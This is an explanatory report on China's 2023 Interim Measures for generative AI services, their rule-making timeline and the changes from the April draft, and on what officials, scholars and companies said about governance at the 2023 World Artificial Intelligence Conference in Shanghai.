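# Generative AI governance at the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference and China's Interim Measures

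## The conference, the regulator and the timetable of the rules

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is an annual conference and trade fair held in Shanghai since 2018. Its sixth edition ran from 6 to 8 July 2023, when Chinese companies were releasing rivals to ChatGPT, the chatbot launched by the American company OpenAI in November 2022. On 13 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. These were China's first binding rules written specifically for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video. They took effect on 15 August.

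Because the two events were so close together, readers may wonder whether anything said in Shanghai influenced the rules. Both events are also part of a longer debate in China about how much to promote the AI industry and how strictly to control it.

### The 2023 programme

At a press briefing on 29 June, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) described the programme as "1+1+2+10+N", meaning one opening ceremony, one closing ceremony, two plenary sessions on technological innovation and industrial development, ten themed forums, and an unspecified number of "ecosystem" forums with partner organisations. The ten themes were foundation models (the large models behind chatbots), smart chips, AI for science, robotics, brain-like intelligence, the metaverse, autonomous driving, data, blockchain, and "rule of law and security".

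Law was one of ten themes, and the event focused heavily on industry. More than 400 exhibitors filled 50,000 square metres, and developers brought over 30 foundation models. *LLMs to Bestride World AI Conference in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2023) reported that the five earlier editions had drawn more than 600,000 visitors in person and produced over 200 industrial projects worth 70 billion yuan. Still, the city listed "governance council" among the conference's purposes and promised forums on AI governance, technology ethics and trustworthy AI. Partners also held forums, including one on the ethical, legal and governance risks of intelligent technology, described in Tongji University's *2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Successfully held* (2023).

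Lawyers were involved in the planning from early on. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization listed a vice-president of the Shanghai Law Society among those present at the kick-off meeting on 28 February, six weeks before the CAC published its draft rules. The organisers therefore did not bring in the legal profession merely to respond to the draft.

### Hosts and issuers

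Eight bodies hosted the conference and seven issued the Interim Measures. The Library of Congress' *China* gives the seven in English. Four bodies did both:

| Body | Hosted WAIC 2023 | Issued the Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | yes | yes |
| National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning) | yes | yes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | yes | yes |
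| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | yes | yes |
| Shanghai Municipal People's Government | yes | no |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | yes | no |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering | yes | no |
| China Association for Science and Technology | yes | no |
| Ministry of Education | no | yes |
| Ministry of Public Security | no | yes |
| National Radio and Television Administration | no | yes |

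The overlap was more than nominal. Xu Xiaolan, a vice-minister of industry, spoke at the opening, according to *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放* (Wang, 2023), a newspaper report from the exhibition floor. Officials of at least four issuing bodies had an easy chance to hear what lawyers and companies thought. However, the people working on the text may not have attended, and the police, education and broadcasting authorities were not among the hosts.

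The four also had better channels than a conference. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that the CAC writes the drafts itself, often with experts from think tanks under the industry and science ministries. It brings in other ministries as co-signatories once a draft becomes final. Its main job is controlling online content, which made it the obvious lead for rules on chatbots.

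### Ranks of law

Chinese legislation has several ranks. Laws rank just below the constitution and are passed by the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its standing committee. The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next. A document is an administrative regulation only if the Premier signs the order promulgating it, as NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* explains. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, while provinces and cities such as Shanghai pass local regulations through their own people's congresses. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), laws and administrative regulations override departmental rules and local regulations.

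The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, as their title suggests. Under the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017), ministries normally title their rules "provisions" or "measures" and may not use "regulations". Because these rules rank low, a ministry cannot use them to add to the duties of citizens or companies without a basis in higher legislation. Article 1 of the Interim Measures therefore cites four statutes: the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information protection, and scientific and technological progress. China had no general AI statute to cite. The State Council listed preparation of a draft AI law in its legislative plan of 31 May 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), a law firm's briefing.

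Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation (the Shanghai Regulation) is a local regulation. On many subjects, a local legislature may act before a national law or administrative regulation exists, but any local provision that contradicts a later one becomes void. Neither a local regulation nor a departmental rule automatically prevails over the other. If they conflict and it is unclear which applies, the question goes to the State Council. It can choose the local regulation on its own authority, but if it prefers the departmental rule, it must refer the matter to the standing committee of the National People's Congress.

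### From draft to force

The CAC had already led two rules in this area, both described in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024). The rule on recommendation algorithms, which pick what users see in a feed, took effect on 1 March 2022 and created a registry where companies file information about their algorithms. The rule on "deep synthesis", an official term for using algorithms to generate or alter content, took effect on 10 January 2023 and requires labels on such content.

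On paper the deep synthesis rule covered most of what ChatGPT does. The authorities had finalised it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, and CAC officials soon judged it inadequate. Its drafters had been thinking of deepfakes, as Sheehan points out. A label helps against a faked video, but it does little about the text a chatbot writes, or about a model that people can turn to almost any purpose. The rule also reached only services that companies provide over the internet, which left offline ones out. So the CAC began again, and this is how 2023 went:

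| Date in 2023 | Event | Distance from WAIC's opening |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | The CAC publishes a draft for comment (the April draft) | 86 days before |
| 10 May | Comments close | 57 days before |
| 23 May | A CAC meeting adopts the Interim Measures | 44 days before |
| 6–8 July | WAIC | |
| 10 July | Date on the order, with seven signatures | 4 days after |
| 13 July | Publication | 7 days after |
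| 15 August | The Interim Measures take effect | 40 days after |

The public had until 10 May to comment on the draft, according to Cao's *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation* (2023). Counting the first and last days, the comment period was 30 days, which is the normal minimum. Foreign businesses had long asked for at least 60 to 90 days, as The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018) notes. The date of adoption appears in the order at the head of the official text of the Interim Measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Xinhua's *China moves to support generative AI, regulate applications* (2023) confirms that the CAC published the text on its website on Thursday 13 July.

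The Interim Measures went from public draft to signature in 90 days, which was quick by the CAC's standards. Going by Sheehan's dates, the same process took 126 days for the rules on recommendation algorithms and 301 for those on deep synthesis. The CAC adopted a text only 13 days after the comment period ended, but the order is dated 48 days after that.

The conference could have influenced the text only during those 48 days. The CAC had adopted it 44 days before WAIC began, so a forum could have changed it only while the other six bodies were still signing off or the CAC was still making small edits to its own version. Some editing at that stage is normal. Under Article 29 of the regulations on rule-making procedure, printed in full in Chinese in the State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), an agency's legal office revises a draft in line with the adopting meeting's comments before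 the head of the agency signs it. The other six bodies had to sign off because, when a subject falls within the powers of two or more departments and calls for a rule, they must make it jointly, and a rule that one of them makes alone is void.

The date of the six bodies' agreement is unknown. The order records that the CAC's meeting adopted the Interim Measures on 23 May and that the six bodies agreed to them, but it does not date the agreement. Xinhua's report and the Library of Congress summary do not date it either. The omission is not suspicious, because Article 30 of the procedure lists what an order must contain and does not include the date of other departments' consent. The six may well have settled their views before 23 May, since drafters must consult the departments whose duties a rule affects during drafting.

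If the last of the six other departments agreed in June, WAIC came too late to affect the text. If agreement was still outstanding in early July, there was very little time for changes, because the conference closed on a Saturday and the order is dated the following Monday. A suggestion made on the first morning would have had to reach the drafters through an official in the hall, be written into the text and be approved by seven heads of department within four days. A changed word is possible, but a new article is much less likely.

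Comparing versions does not settle whether speeches at the conference influenced the rules, because the public has the April draft and the signed text but not the version of 23 May. The two public versions differ a good deal, and Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers who analysed the final text, attribute the revisions to public feedback on the draft. Comments had closed eight weeks before WAIC opened. Someone who spoke at the conference could have sent in comments in April, but any influence would then have come from those comments rather than the speech.

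Some reporting points the other way. On 11 July, Reuters' *China to lay down AI rules with emphasis on content control* (2023) relayed a Financial Times story that the CAC planned to require companies to obtain a licence before releasing generative AI systems. China Economic Review's *China drawing up tighter AI rules* summarised the story as saying the rules were still "being finalised as early as this month". But the order is dated 10 July, so the newspaper's sources were either out of date or describing a text that was complete but unpublished. Sheehan's paper, published on 10 July, also describes Chinese scholars and companies as still debating the draft. Well-informed outsiders seem not to have known that the CAC had adopted a text seven weeks earlier, and some of the speakers in Shanghai may not have known either.

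### "Development" and "security"

Article 3 of the Interim Measures commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security. Both terms have broader meanings in Chinese policy language than their English translations do.

"Development" means growth in the nation's economy and technology, with the state actively helping it along. The Legislation Law makes economic development the "central task" of legislation. In Articles 5 and 6 of the Interim Measures, the state encourages uses of generative AI in every industry, home-grown algorithms and chips, shared computing power and public stores of training data. This is an industrial policy that goes well beyond leaving companies alone. Officials often speak of "healthy development", which means growth within limits the state accepts. The phrase was already in the first article of the April draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues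 (2023) as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

Sheehan notes that *anquan*, the word translated as "security", also means "safety". The word appears in the title of WAIC's forum theme on law, which the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2023) printed on opening day. In the Interim Measures it has several senses. Article 6 favours "secure" chips and software, Article 13 concerns a safe and stable service for users, and Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The political sense is the most prominent. Article 4 bans content that incites separatism or subversion of state power, harms national security or damages the country's image. It also bans content involving terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. None of the 24 articles addresses "AI safety" in the sense of keeping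 powerful models under human control.

Article 3 also provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, the official phrase for regulating a new industry lightly at first while watching for harm. Supervision is also to be "graded and classified", meaning that its strictness depends on the type of service and its risk. The Shanghai Municipal Government had promised an "inclusive, prudent, and innovation-friendly approach" at its briefing on 29 June, two weeks before the Interim Measures came out, but the similarity means little because the words are stock vocabulary.

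In official usage, development and security support each other. The published questions and answers on the rules, reproduced in the Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, quote Xi Jinping telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, in one sentence to value the development of general-purpose AI and to guard against its risks. The phrase "equal weight" provides no method for resolving conflicts between the two aims, and commentators have interpreted the balance differently. A Chinese commentary by Li, Yao and Ou (2023), *财经三人谈:新规出台,如何推动生成式人工智能发展向上向善*, reads Articles 3 and 4 as a sign that the rules mainly emphasize support for development. Sheehan, writing before the final text appeared, ranked political control of information first among the aims behind China's AI rules, with leadership in AI further down. A month later, *China's censors back down on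 generative AI* (2023), from the German China research institute MERICS, argued that the CAC had been forced to soften its demands on developers.

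## What officials and legal scholars said at the conference

Most of the speakers whom journalists quoted in Shanghai wanted both a bigger AI industry and clearer rules for it, but few discussed how to write those rules. The officials talked mainly about industry. The press reported an argument about the law itself from only one legal scholar, Wang Liming of Renmin University in Beijing.

### Wang Liming on who is liable

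Wang, a specialist in civil law, called potential infringement disputes the biggest challenge for generative AI, according to China Daily's *Ethical governance of AI urged at WAIC* (2023). Wang said the difficulty lay in defining "the subject of infringement", a Chinese legal term for the person who commits the wrong, and in deciding what that person owes the victim. The newspaper treated this as a point about intellectual property, but the Chinese word usually translated as "infringement" also covers harm to reputation and privacy, so Wang may have meant more than copyright.

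When a chatbot produces a false and damaging statement about a real person, it is unclear who should be liable, because a user typed the question, one company runs the service, another may have trained the model, and no human wrote the statement. Wang, as reported, named this problem but did not propose a solution. Three years later, scholars had still not solved it. *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (Xu Wei, 2026), a paper on damages that the Shanghai Law Society posted in October 2026, lists developers, application providers, deployers, sellers and even users as parties who might have to pay. Xu adds that scholars are far from agreeing on when a provider is liable. Some would make the victim prove that the provider was at fault, some would presume fault unless the provider can disprove it, some would hold the provider liable regardless of fault, and some would vary the rule with the setting.

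The choice matters for the balance between development and security because it decides how much risk a company takes on when it opens a chatbot to the public. It also matters when the harm arises. Xu argues that companies choose their training data deliberately, so they cannot blame the model's unpredictability for infringements at that stage. They have much less control over what the model then generates. Once a victim has complained, the issue is whether the provider took the necessary steps to stop the harm. For generated content, Xu favors modest damages that usually leave out mental distress, because the fault is negligence and a single conversation often reaches few people. China Daily did not report Wang's position on these questions.

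Wang thought China's existing law was enough to resolve infringements for the time being, but also wanted compliance standards soon and perhaps legislation specifically for generative AI. These views seem to conflict, since the law hardly looks sufficient if nobody can say who the wrongdoer is, but they are compatible if courts and companies need different things. A judge can apply general principles of tort, the law of compensation for harm, to a dispute after harm has occurred, but those principles don't much help a company work out beforehand which checks will keep it out of court. This is a reconstruction, because the newspaper printed Wang's conclusions without the reasoning.

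The timing is also odd, because six days after the China Daily article the CAC published rules that made providers responsible as producers of online content. Wang may not have known about the finished text, or may have meant a statute on liability, which the Interim Measures are not. In November 2026, *以良法善治 护航智能向善* (China National Radio, 2026) still described a comprehensive AI law as work that the country was speeding up. The Supreme People's Court had already issued its first opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, covering subjects including personality rights, self-driving cars and copyright.

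### The industry ministry and the companies

Ren Aiguang, a deputy department head who works on science and technology at the industry ministry, said the ministry would keep strengthening its system of governance and support the drafting of industrial standards, guidance and regulations. It had set up two expert committees on technology ethics in April. Ren said the aim was to drive the "high-quality development" of the AI industry, and so appears to have treated rules as a tool of industrial policy. China Daily did not report that Ren saw any conflict between regulation and development, or that Ren specified which rules the ministry had in mind.

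Xu Xiaolan, the vice-minister who spoke at the opening on 6 July, focused on growth. According to the journalist Wang Ke, Xu said the core AI industry was worth 500 billion yuan and had more than 4,300 companies. The ministry's next task was to bring AI into the rest of the economy and build a complete supply chain, from chips through software frameworks to large models. Wang was writing for a financial newspaper and would naturally have focused on the numbers, so Xu may have made remarks about governance that went unreported.

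Zhou Kezhang, chairman of the large construction company China Construction Eighth Engineering Division, made the clearest call for rules from business. Zhou warned that a leak of confidential data could be fatal for a company and urgently wanted standards, along with instructions and rules for using AI. Ordinary firms face this risk as well as AI developers, because anyone who types a company document into an outside chatbot gives it to whoever runs the service. Zhou wanted protection for businesses that use AI, which is different from protecting the public from what AI produces.

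According to *冰与火之争* (2023), in the Shanghai daily Xinmin Evening News, Tang Daosheng, who runs the internet company Tencent's cloud business, recommended a commercial solution in which clients install models privately, with access controls and encryption. His colleague Wu Yunsheng listed "security and compliance concerns," limited computing power, poor data and high cost as obstacles to building industry-specific models, according to *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* (2023), from the Shanghai English-language news site SHINE. Wu's remark about compliance was about the closest any company came in these reports to complaining about regulation. The reports mention no objections to the April draft from executives at the conference, though some may have gone unreported.

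### UNESCO and the scientists

The United Nations speakers raised broader concerns. On Friday 7 July, Shahbaz Khan, who directs the East Asia office of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, compared AI to the great inventions of ancient times. He said he expected it to reshape society, economies and education, and warned of ethical challenges that needed immediate attention. China Daily did not report any specific measures he wanted China to take.

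Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's assistant director-general for the social and human sciences, spoke by video to the Intelligent Society Forum in Shanghai's Yangpu District, as SHINE's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023) reported. Ramos said AI could benefit science, productivity and growth, but warned that systems trained on biased data can reproduce discrimination and further marginalize women and under-represented groups, and that language models emit a lot of carbon dioxide. Ramos pointed to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, whose principles include proportionality, non-discrimination, fairness and sustainability. At a separate forum on women in AI, Siddharth Chatterjee, the UN's coordinator in China, called for more women among developers to guard against gender bias in algorithms.

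Qiao Yu, a professor at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, told a forum on 7 July that large models had grown from around ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than a trillion, but researchers had still not explained how deep learning works internally. Qiao said people were already using these systems everywhere before understanding them. Other experts at the forum thought that AI did not yet threaten human life but that there were grounds for concern about safety.

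He Jifeng, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said an AI system can be trusted only if its data and network are secure, someone is accountable for its behaviour, its algorithms are explainable, and it meets legal and ethical standards. A regulator could require most of these, but explainability is hard to require of models that, according to Qiao, even their builders do not understand.

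Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the American company Meta, was the only speaker in this coverage to argue openly against strict regulation. He preferred open-source development, in which companies publish their models for others to use and inspect. He thought machines that understood the physical world and had good goals would learn to limit their own behaviour. He said researchers should start with a machine like a well-behaved mouse, move up to ones like a dog and a monkey, and test each in simulation. His proposal does not address how a government should treat the chatbots already on sale.

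These speakers worried about compensation, leaked secrets, bias and unexplained models. None is on record discussing the ban on politically harmful content, the most prominent kind of "security" in the Interim Measures. This is weak evidence against the idea that the conference shaped the rules, although newspapers in China would also have had good reason to leave out any discussion of censorship.

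### Documents released during the conference

Several institutions launched documents on ethics and safety at the conference. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, was involved in two of them.

| Document | Issued by | What the press reported of its contents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory convention on generative AI ethics, a draft for comment | CAICT's research centre on science and technology ethics | An invitation to universities, research institutions and companies to join |
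| Ethical guidelines for foundation models | Tongji University | Aims to address the risks of models like ChatGPT and encourage developers to put ethical guidelines into practice |
| AI risk assessment | Tongji University | Released with the guidelines; no method or findings reported |
| White paper on legal responsibility in autonomous driving | Tongji University and the internet company Baidu | Legal issues raised by cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over |
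| Proposal on trustworthy AI | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Wuhan University and Ant Group | More research on trustworthy AI, and more awareness of data governance, privacy and ethics |

All of these were voluntary or advisory. CAICT released its convention on Friday 7 July, three days before the date on the Interim Measures. Bi Chunli, deputy head of the centre that wrote it, hoped that joint effort would put the industry on a "better and healthier" path. "Self-regulation" is a loose description of the convention, since its drafters worked for an institute under one of the seven bodies issuing the binding rules. Still, CAICT was only beginning to collect comments, which suggests that its work was separate from the Measures.

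CAICT also started a group for companies working on large models, with more than a dozen members including Alibaba, Baidu and the online retailer JD. Its tasks again combined industrial promotion with governance: setting up an open platform for models, arranging exchanges between industry and universities, and reducing "potential governance risks".

Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, had a commercial interest in the subject. When it endorsed the trustworthy-AI proposal, it was also showing a new version of a testing platform developed with Tsinghua University. The platform uses generative AI to test other generative models for hundreds of risks in data security, content security and technology ethics. Ant's proposal is evidence that the company sincerely wanted safer models and also stood to gain from standards that would increase demand for testing tools.

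The institutions had settled on the documents' subjects, and probably written most of the text, before the conference's first forum opened. On 29 June the Shanghai Municipal Government had already announced that the event would unveil work on the ethics of foundation models, risk assessment, the legal governance of autonomous driving, and a "generative artificial intelligence initiative". These subjects nearly match the list in the table.

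### How the organisers described the balance

At the same briefing, the city promised that the conference would "continue to prioritize agile governance". The phrase usually means adjusting rules as a technology changes instead of settling them early. That is consistent with "inclusive and prudent", the stock phrase the city used in the next sentence, and with Wang Liming's approach of relying on existing law until experience shows what special rules are needed.

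The city then said the new documents would help create a "secure, stable, and standardized development environment" for innovation and industrial use. It presented security as something industry needs in order to grow. Ren talked about standards in the same way, and Zhou wanted them for much the same reason. The organisers did not describe a case in which safety might require a company to delay or abandon a product, which is when a government has to show how it weighs safety against growth.

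### Gaps in the press record

The forum on "rule of law and security" was the most likely place for a discussion of the pending rules. A few searches in Chinese found no account of it, so its hosts and speakers remain unknown, as does whether anyone from the CAC attended or mentioned the April draft. The Shanghai Law Society may have been involved. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization reported that the society spoke as a conference partner at the kick-off meeting in February. A published programme or a law society newsletter could supply the missing details and might change this account considerably.

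More than 1,400 guests had confirmed that they would attend the conference, but the press quoted perhaps a dozen of them on governance, usually in a sentence or two and without a transcript. *Multiple forums on AI governance held during WAIC* (2023), from China's international state broadcaster CGTN, consists of two sentences and names no forum or speaker. Two other items report calls that almost any speaker at such an event would probably make. CGTN's *Developing trustworthy and responsible AI essential* (2023) opens with unnamed experts calling for trustworthy and responsible AI, and *当AI沾染人类恶习之后* (2023), in the magazine Xinmin Weekly, has experts, scholars and practitioners calling for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable".

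Several of the most useful remarks, including Wang's, Ren's and Zhou's, come from one China Daily article, which does not name the forum where any of the three spoke. The article also lists LeCun among the endorsers of the March 2023 open letter that urged a six-month pause in giant AI experiments. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument in Shanghai, and the article's list of signatories is not safe to rely on.

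Reports of the same speaker also differ. Xinmin Evening News reported that LeCun called open source a better way than strict regulation. *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), a report of the opening by the news site 环球网, quotes him as calling it the only way to make AI platforms safe, beneficial and useful. He Jifeng's conditions for trustworthy AI include explainable algorithms in the Chinese newspaper but not in SHINE's English version. These differences are small, but they are a reason not to rely much on the exact wording of any remark, including Wang's.

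Some of the coverage probably came from prepared material. SHINE cited a Yangpu official as saying that the Intelligent Society Forum had focused on operating models, laws, standards, policy systems and institutional mechanisms for an "intelligent society". Tongji University listed the aims of its forum using the same items in the same order. The official's summary therefore shows what the organisers planned to discuss, but little about what the experts concluded.

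China Daily, SHINE and 环球网 quoted no CAC official and nobody who mentioned the April draft. A columnist in Xinmin Evening News came closest, writing on 8 July that copyright disputes, fraud and prohibited content all called for laws to fit large models with a "seat belt". The column does not indicate that such rules would be published five days later. State-run and local newspapers covering a showcase for Chinese industry had little reason to print complaints about an officially pending draft, so these omissions are weak evidence about what people said at the conference.

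Governance had a smaller place at the 2023 conference than at the 2024 one. A Wenhui Daily reporter wrote on 5 July 2024 that every edition had given part of its programme to the subject, but that none before that year's had covered it so fully or at such a high level. The reporter counted at least ten high-level forums on safety and governance in 2024. The programmes support this claim, though a Shanghai newspaper might be expected to favour the current edition. In 2023, law and security together made up one of ten themes, while the 2024 event added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its name and issued a declaration on the subject at its opening.

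## What the Interim Measures require and how they differ from the April draft

The two published texts are better evidence of how the regulators weighed development against security than press coverage of the conference, because newspapers quoted nobody there on the wording of the coming rules. Between the April draft and the July Measures, the regulators loosened most of the duties on accuracy, training data and internal use. They kept the ban on political content and widened it in places.

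### What providers must do

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers any service that uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China (English translation in AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. News, publishing, film and the arts may have separate rules, which take priority. The definition of a provider includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (Luo, Dan and Ponder, 2023) concludes that both the developer of a model and the company that builds a chatbot on it could count as providers.

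Article 3 sets out principles, including equal weight on development and security, but contains no specific requirements for providers. It calls for graded supervision without listing any grades. Under Article 16, ministries are to write the rules for graded supervision later, each in its own field.

Article 4 applies to users as well as providers. Both must uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including prosperity and friendliness. They must not generate content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, such as incitement to subversion or separatism. They must also respect intellectual property, trade secrets, privacy and reputation. Finally, they must take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination and to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate.

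Articles 5 and 6 offer support for industry, including shared computing power and public training data. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) explains that companies wanted these because American export controls had made advanced chips hard to get and Chinese-language text was scarce online. The two articles set no budget or deadline, so their value depended on what ministries and cities did next.

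Under Article 7, providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, avoid infringing intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The article does not explain when training on someone's work counts as infringement. In the law paper *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) expects courts or later legislation to decide that.

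The Interim Measures impose two separate labelling duties. Article 8 requires clear instructions and training for the people who label training data, and spot checks of their work. Article 12 requires providers to label output such as images and video in line with the earlier deep synthesis rule, so that viewers know a machine made it.

Article 9 makes a provider responsible as a "producer" of online information content. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, trace this term to 2019 CAC rules, which distinguish producers, who create and publish content, from the platforms that carry it and the people who use it. A chatbot company does not fit easily among the producers, because its users prompt the content. The article also requires a service agreement with registered users, though Sun and Zeng argue that a provider cannot use the agreement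 to pass all its liability to them. These provisions do not settle Wang Liming's question about who should compensate a victim.

A provider that finds illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through retraining or similar measures, and report to the authorities (Article 14). If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, and must keep records and report them. Other articles require providers to set up a complaints channel and to protect minors from becoming too dependent on the service.

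Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Interim Measures do not define either term. Luo and colleagues infer from other Chinese rules that regulators have in mind forums, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos and webcasts. It is up to the CAC to decide whether a general chatbot belongs on that list.

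Inspectors may ask a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work (Article 19). The provider must also give "necessary" technical and data support. This wording is looser than Sun and Zeng suggest when they read it as an explicit duty to hand over the actual data and algorithms. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

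Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against services from abroad that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. The article does not ban people in China from using foreign chatbots. But Duan and colleagues think the authorities could directly punish a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own public product.

Those punishments come mainly from existing statutes (Article 21). Where the statutes have no applicable provision, the authorities may issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order a correction. If the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious, they may suspend the service.

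### What changed between April and July

The table compares the Interim Measures with the April draft, using the Chinese text and the DigiChina translation by Huang and colleagues. Article numbers are in brackets.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principle | Support for home-grown basic technology (3) | Equal weight on development and security (3) |
| Research and internal use | Not clearly exempt (2) | Exempt (2) |
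| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" (4) | Effective measures to improve it (4) |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it (7) | Effective measures to improve it (7) |
| Users' real names | Required (9) | No mention |
| Profiling of users | Banned (11) | No mention |
| Banned content that a user reports or the provider finds | Retraining or similar within three months to prevent a repeat (15) | Retraining or similar, with no deadline (14) |
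| Reports to the authorities | No such duty | Required for illegal content and illegal use (14) |
| Security assessment | All public services, before launch (6) | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people (17) |
| The rules' own fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (20) | None (21) |

The change on accuracy probably mattered most to developers. In 2023, nobody could build a language model that never made things up. Read literally, the draft would have put any chatbot in breach after a single wrong answer. The final text instead requires providers to make a proper effort to ensure accuracy, which Zhang compares to a negligence standard.

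The three-month deadline would have been expensive. The China Project points out that companies would have had to retrain models outside their normal development cycle and keep supporting old ones. Developers of open-source models, who often have little money and no control over copies of their models, would have struggled most.

Some deletions changed less than they seem to. Duan and colleagues note that a service may still need to check users' real names under other internet rules. Dropping the profiling ban gives companies more room to use what people type to improve their models, but the personal information law still applies. The Library of Congress says the final text no longer holds providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources. The sentence that did so was deleted, but Article 7 still requires lawful sources and now extends that requirement to foundation models.

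Removing the fine is also a small concession, because a large internet company would hardly notice 100,000 yuan. Regulators can still impose fines under the statutes. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. Regulators also kept the power to suspend services, which could cost a company far more than 100,000 yuan.

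The final text is stricter in a few places. It adds duties to report illegal content and users, and extends the ban to content that harms "national security and interests", the country's image or social stability. But the regulators deleted a catch-all ban on content that might disturb economic or social order, and narrowed the ban on "false information" to harmful false information. They also tied the whole list of banned content to what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. These changes gave providers some legal certainty about the ban but no more political freedom.

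### One company under both texts

The Interim Measures exempt an insurance company's use of a chatbot to help its staff draft letters, but the April draft may have covered it, depending on how one reads a comma. In the DigiChina translation, the draft applies to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and, separately, to public services, which would cover the insurer. The Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using such products in order to serve the public, which would exclude the insurer. Given this ambiguity, a cautious lawyer would have assumed that the draft applied.

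Even where the exemption applies, the personal information law still covers cases such as staff pasting customers' medical records into the chatbot. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the supplier. Cooley (2023), a law firm, warns that "to the public" is undefined and might include services sold to businesses. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's own WeChat account that supports exempting both internal use and supply between organisations, which is reassuring but not legally binding.

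The insurer then puts the chatbot on its website for customers. Under the draft, it would first have had to submit a security assessment to the CAC, file its algorithm and collect users' real names. Under the final text, it needs the assessment and filing only if the chatbot could sway opinion or mobilise people. A tool that only answers questions about claims probably could not, but if the chatbot will discuss any topic, the company would be wise to ask whether it needs them. Either way, the insurer must sign agreements with registered users, state what the service is for and open a complaints channel. Article 7 has no exception for models trained while they were still internal, so the insurer may also need to show where the old training data came from.

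If a company's chatbot told a customer the wrong deadline for a claim, this would breach the accuracy rule in the April draft, and the company would have three months to stop it from happening again. Under the final text, the mistake is probably not "illegal content", and the company can defend itself by showing it took effective measures to improve accuracy, though the customer may still sue.

If the chatbot instead produces a paragraph calling for Taiwan's independence, the insurer violates both the April draft and the final text. The final text sets no fixed deadline for retraining, but it requires the insurer to report itself to the authorities.

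### Why the regulators softened the draft

Duan and colleagues attribute the revisions to public comments, which are the best-supported explanation for the details. According to MERICS, Chinese AI specialists had asked for major revisions to the clauses on the accuracy of training data. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other companies as sources of input, along with research institutes tied to the industry ministry. They rely on public statements about the draft and say only that this input "appears" to have played a role. Still, the changes closely match the technical complaints, and companies had influenced a CAC rule before. Sheehan found that they had persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes".

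A second explanation is the influence of the ministries that joined as issuers. The China Project sees the science ministry as a counterweight to the CAC, and Zhang thinks the text resulted from intense negotiations that the supporters of AI development won. Article 1's new reference to the law on scientific and technological progress, which the science ministry oversees, fits this explanation.

Other ministries' signatures prove little by themselves, since the CAC usually adds them only at the final stage. But the signatories in 2023 included the economic planners and the science ministry, which had not signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis, as the industry and police ministries had. The China Project also sees significance in the two being listed above the industry ministry, but the education ministry is above it too, so the order may just be protocol. Nobody has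 published an account of the negotiations, and Zhang's description of them is an inference from the result.

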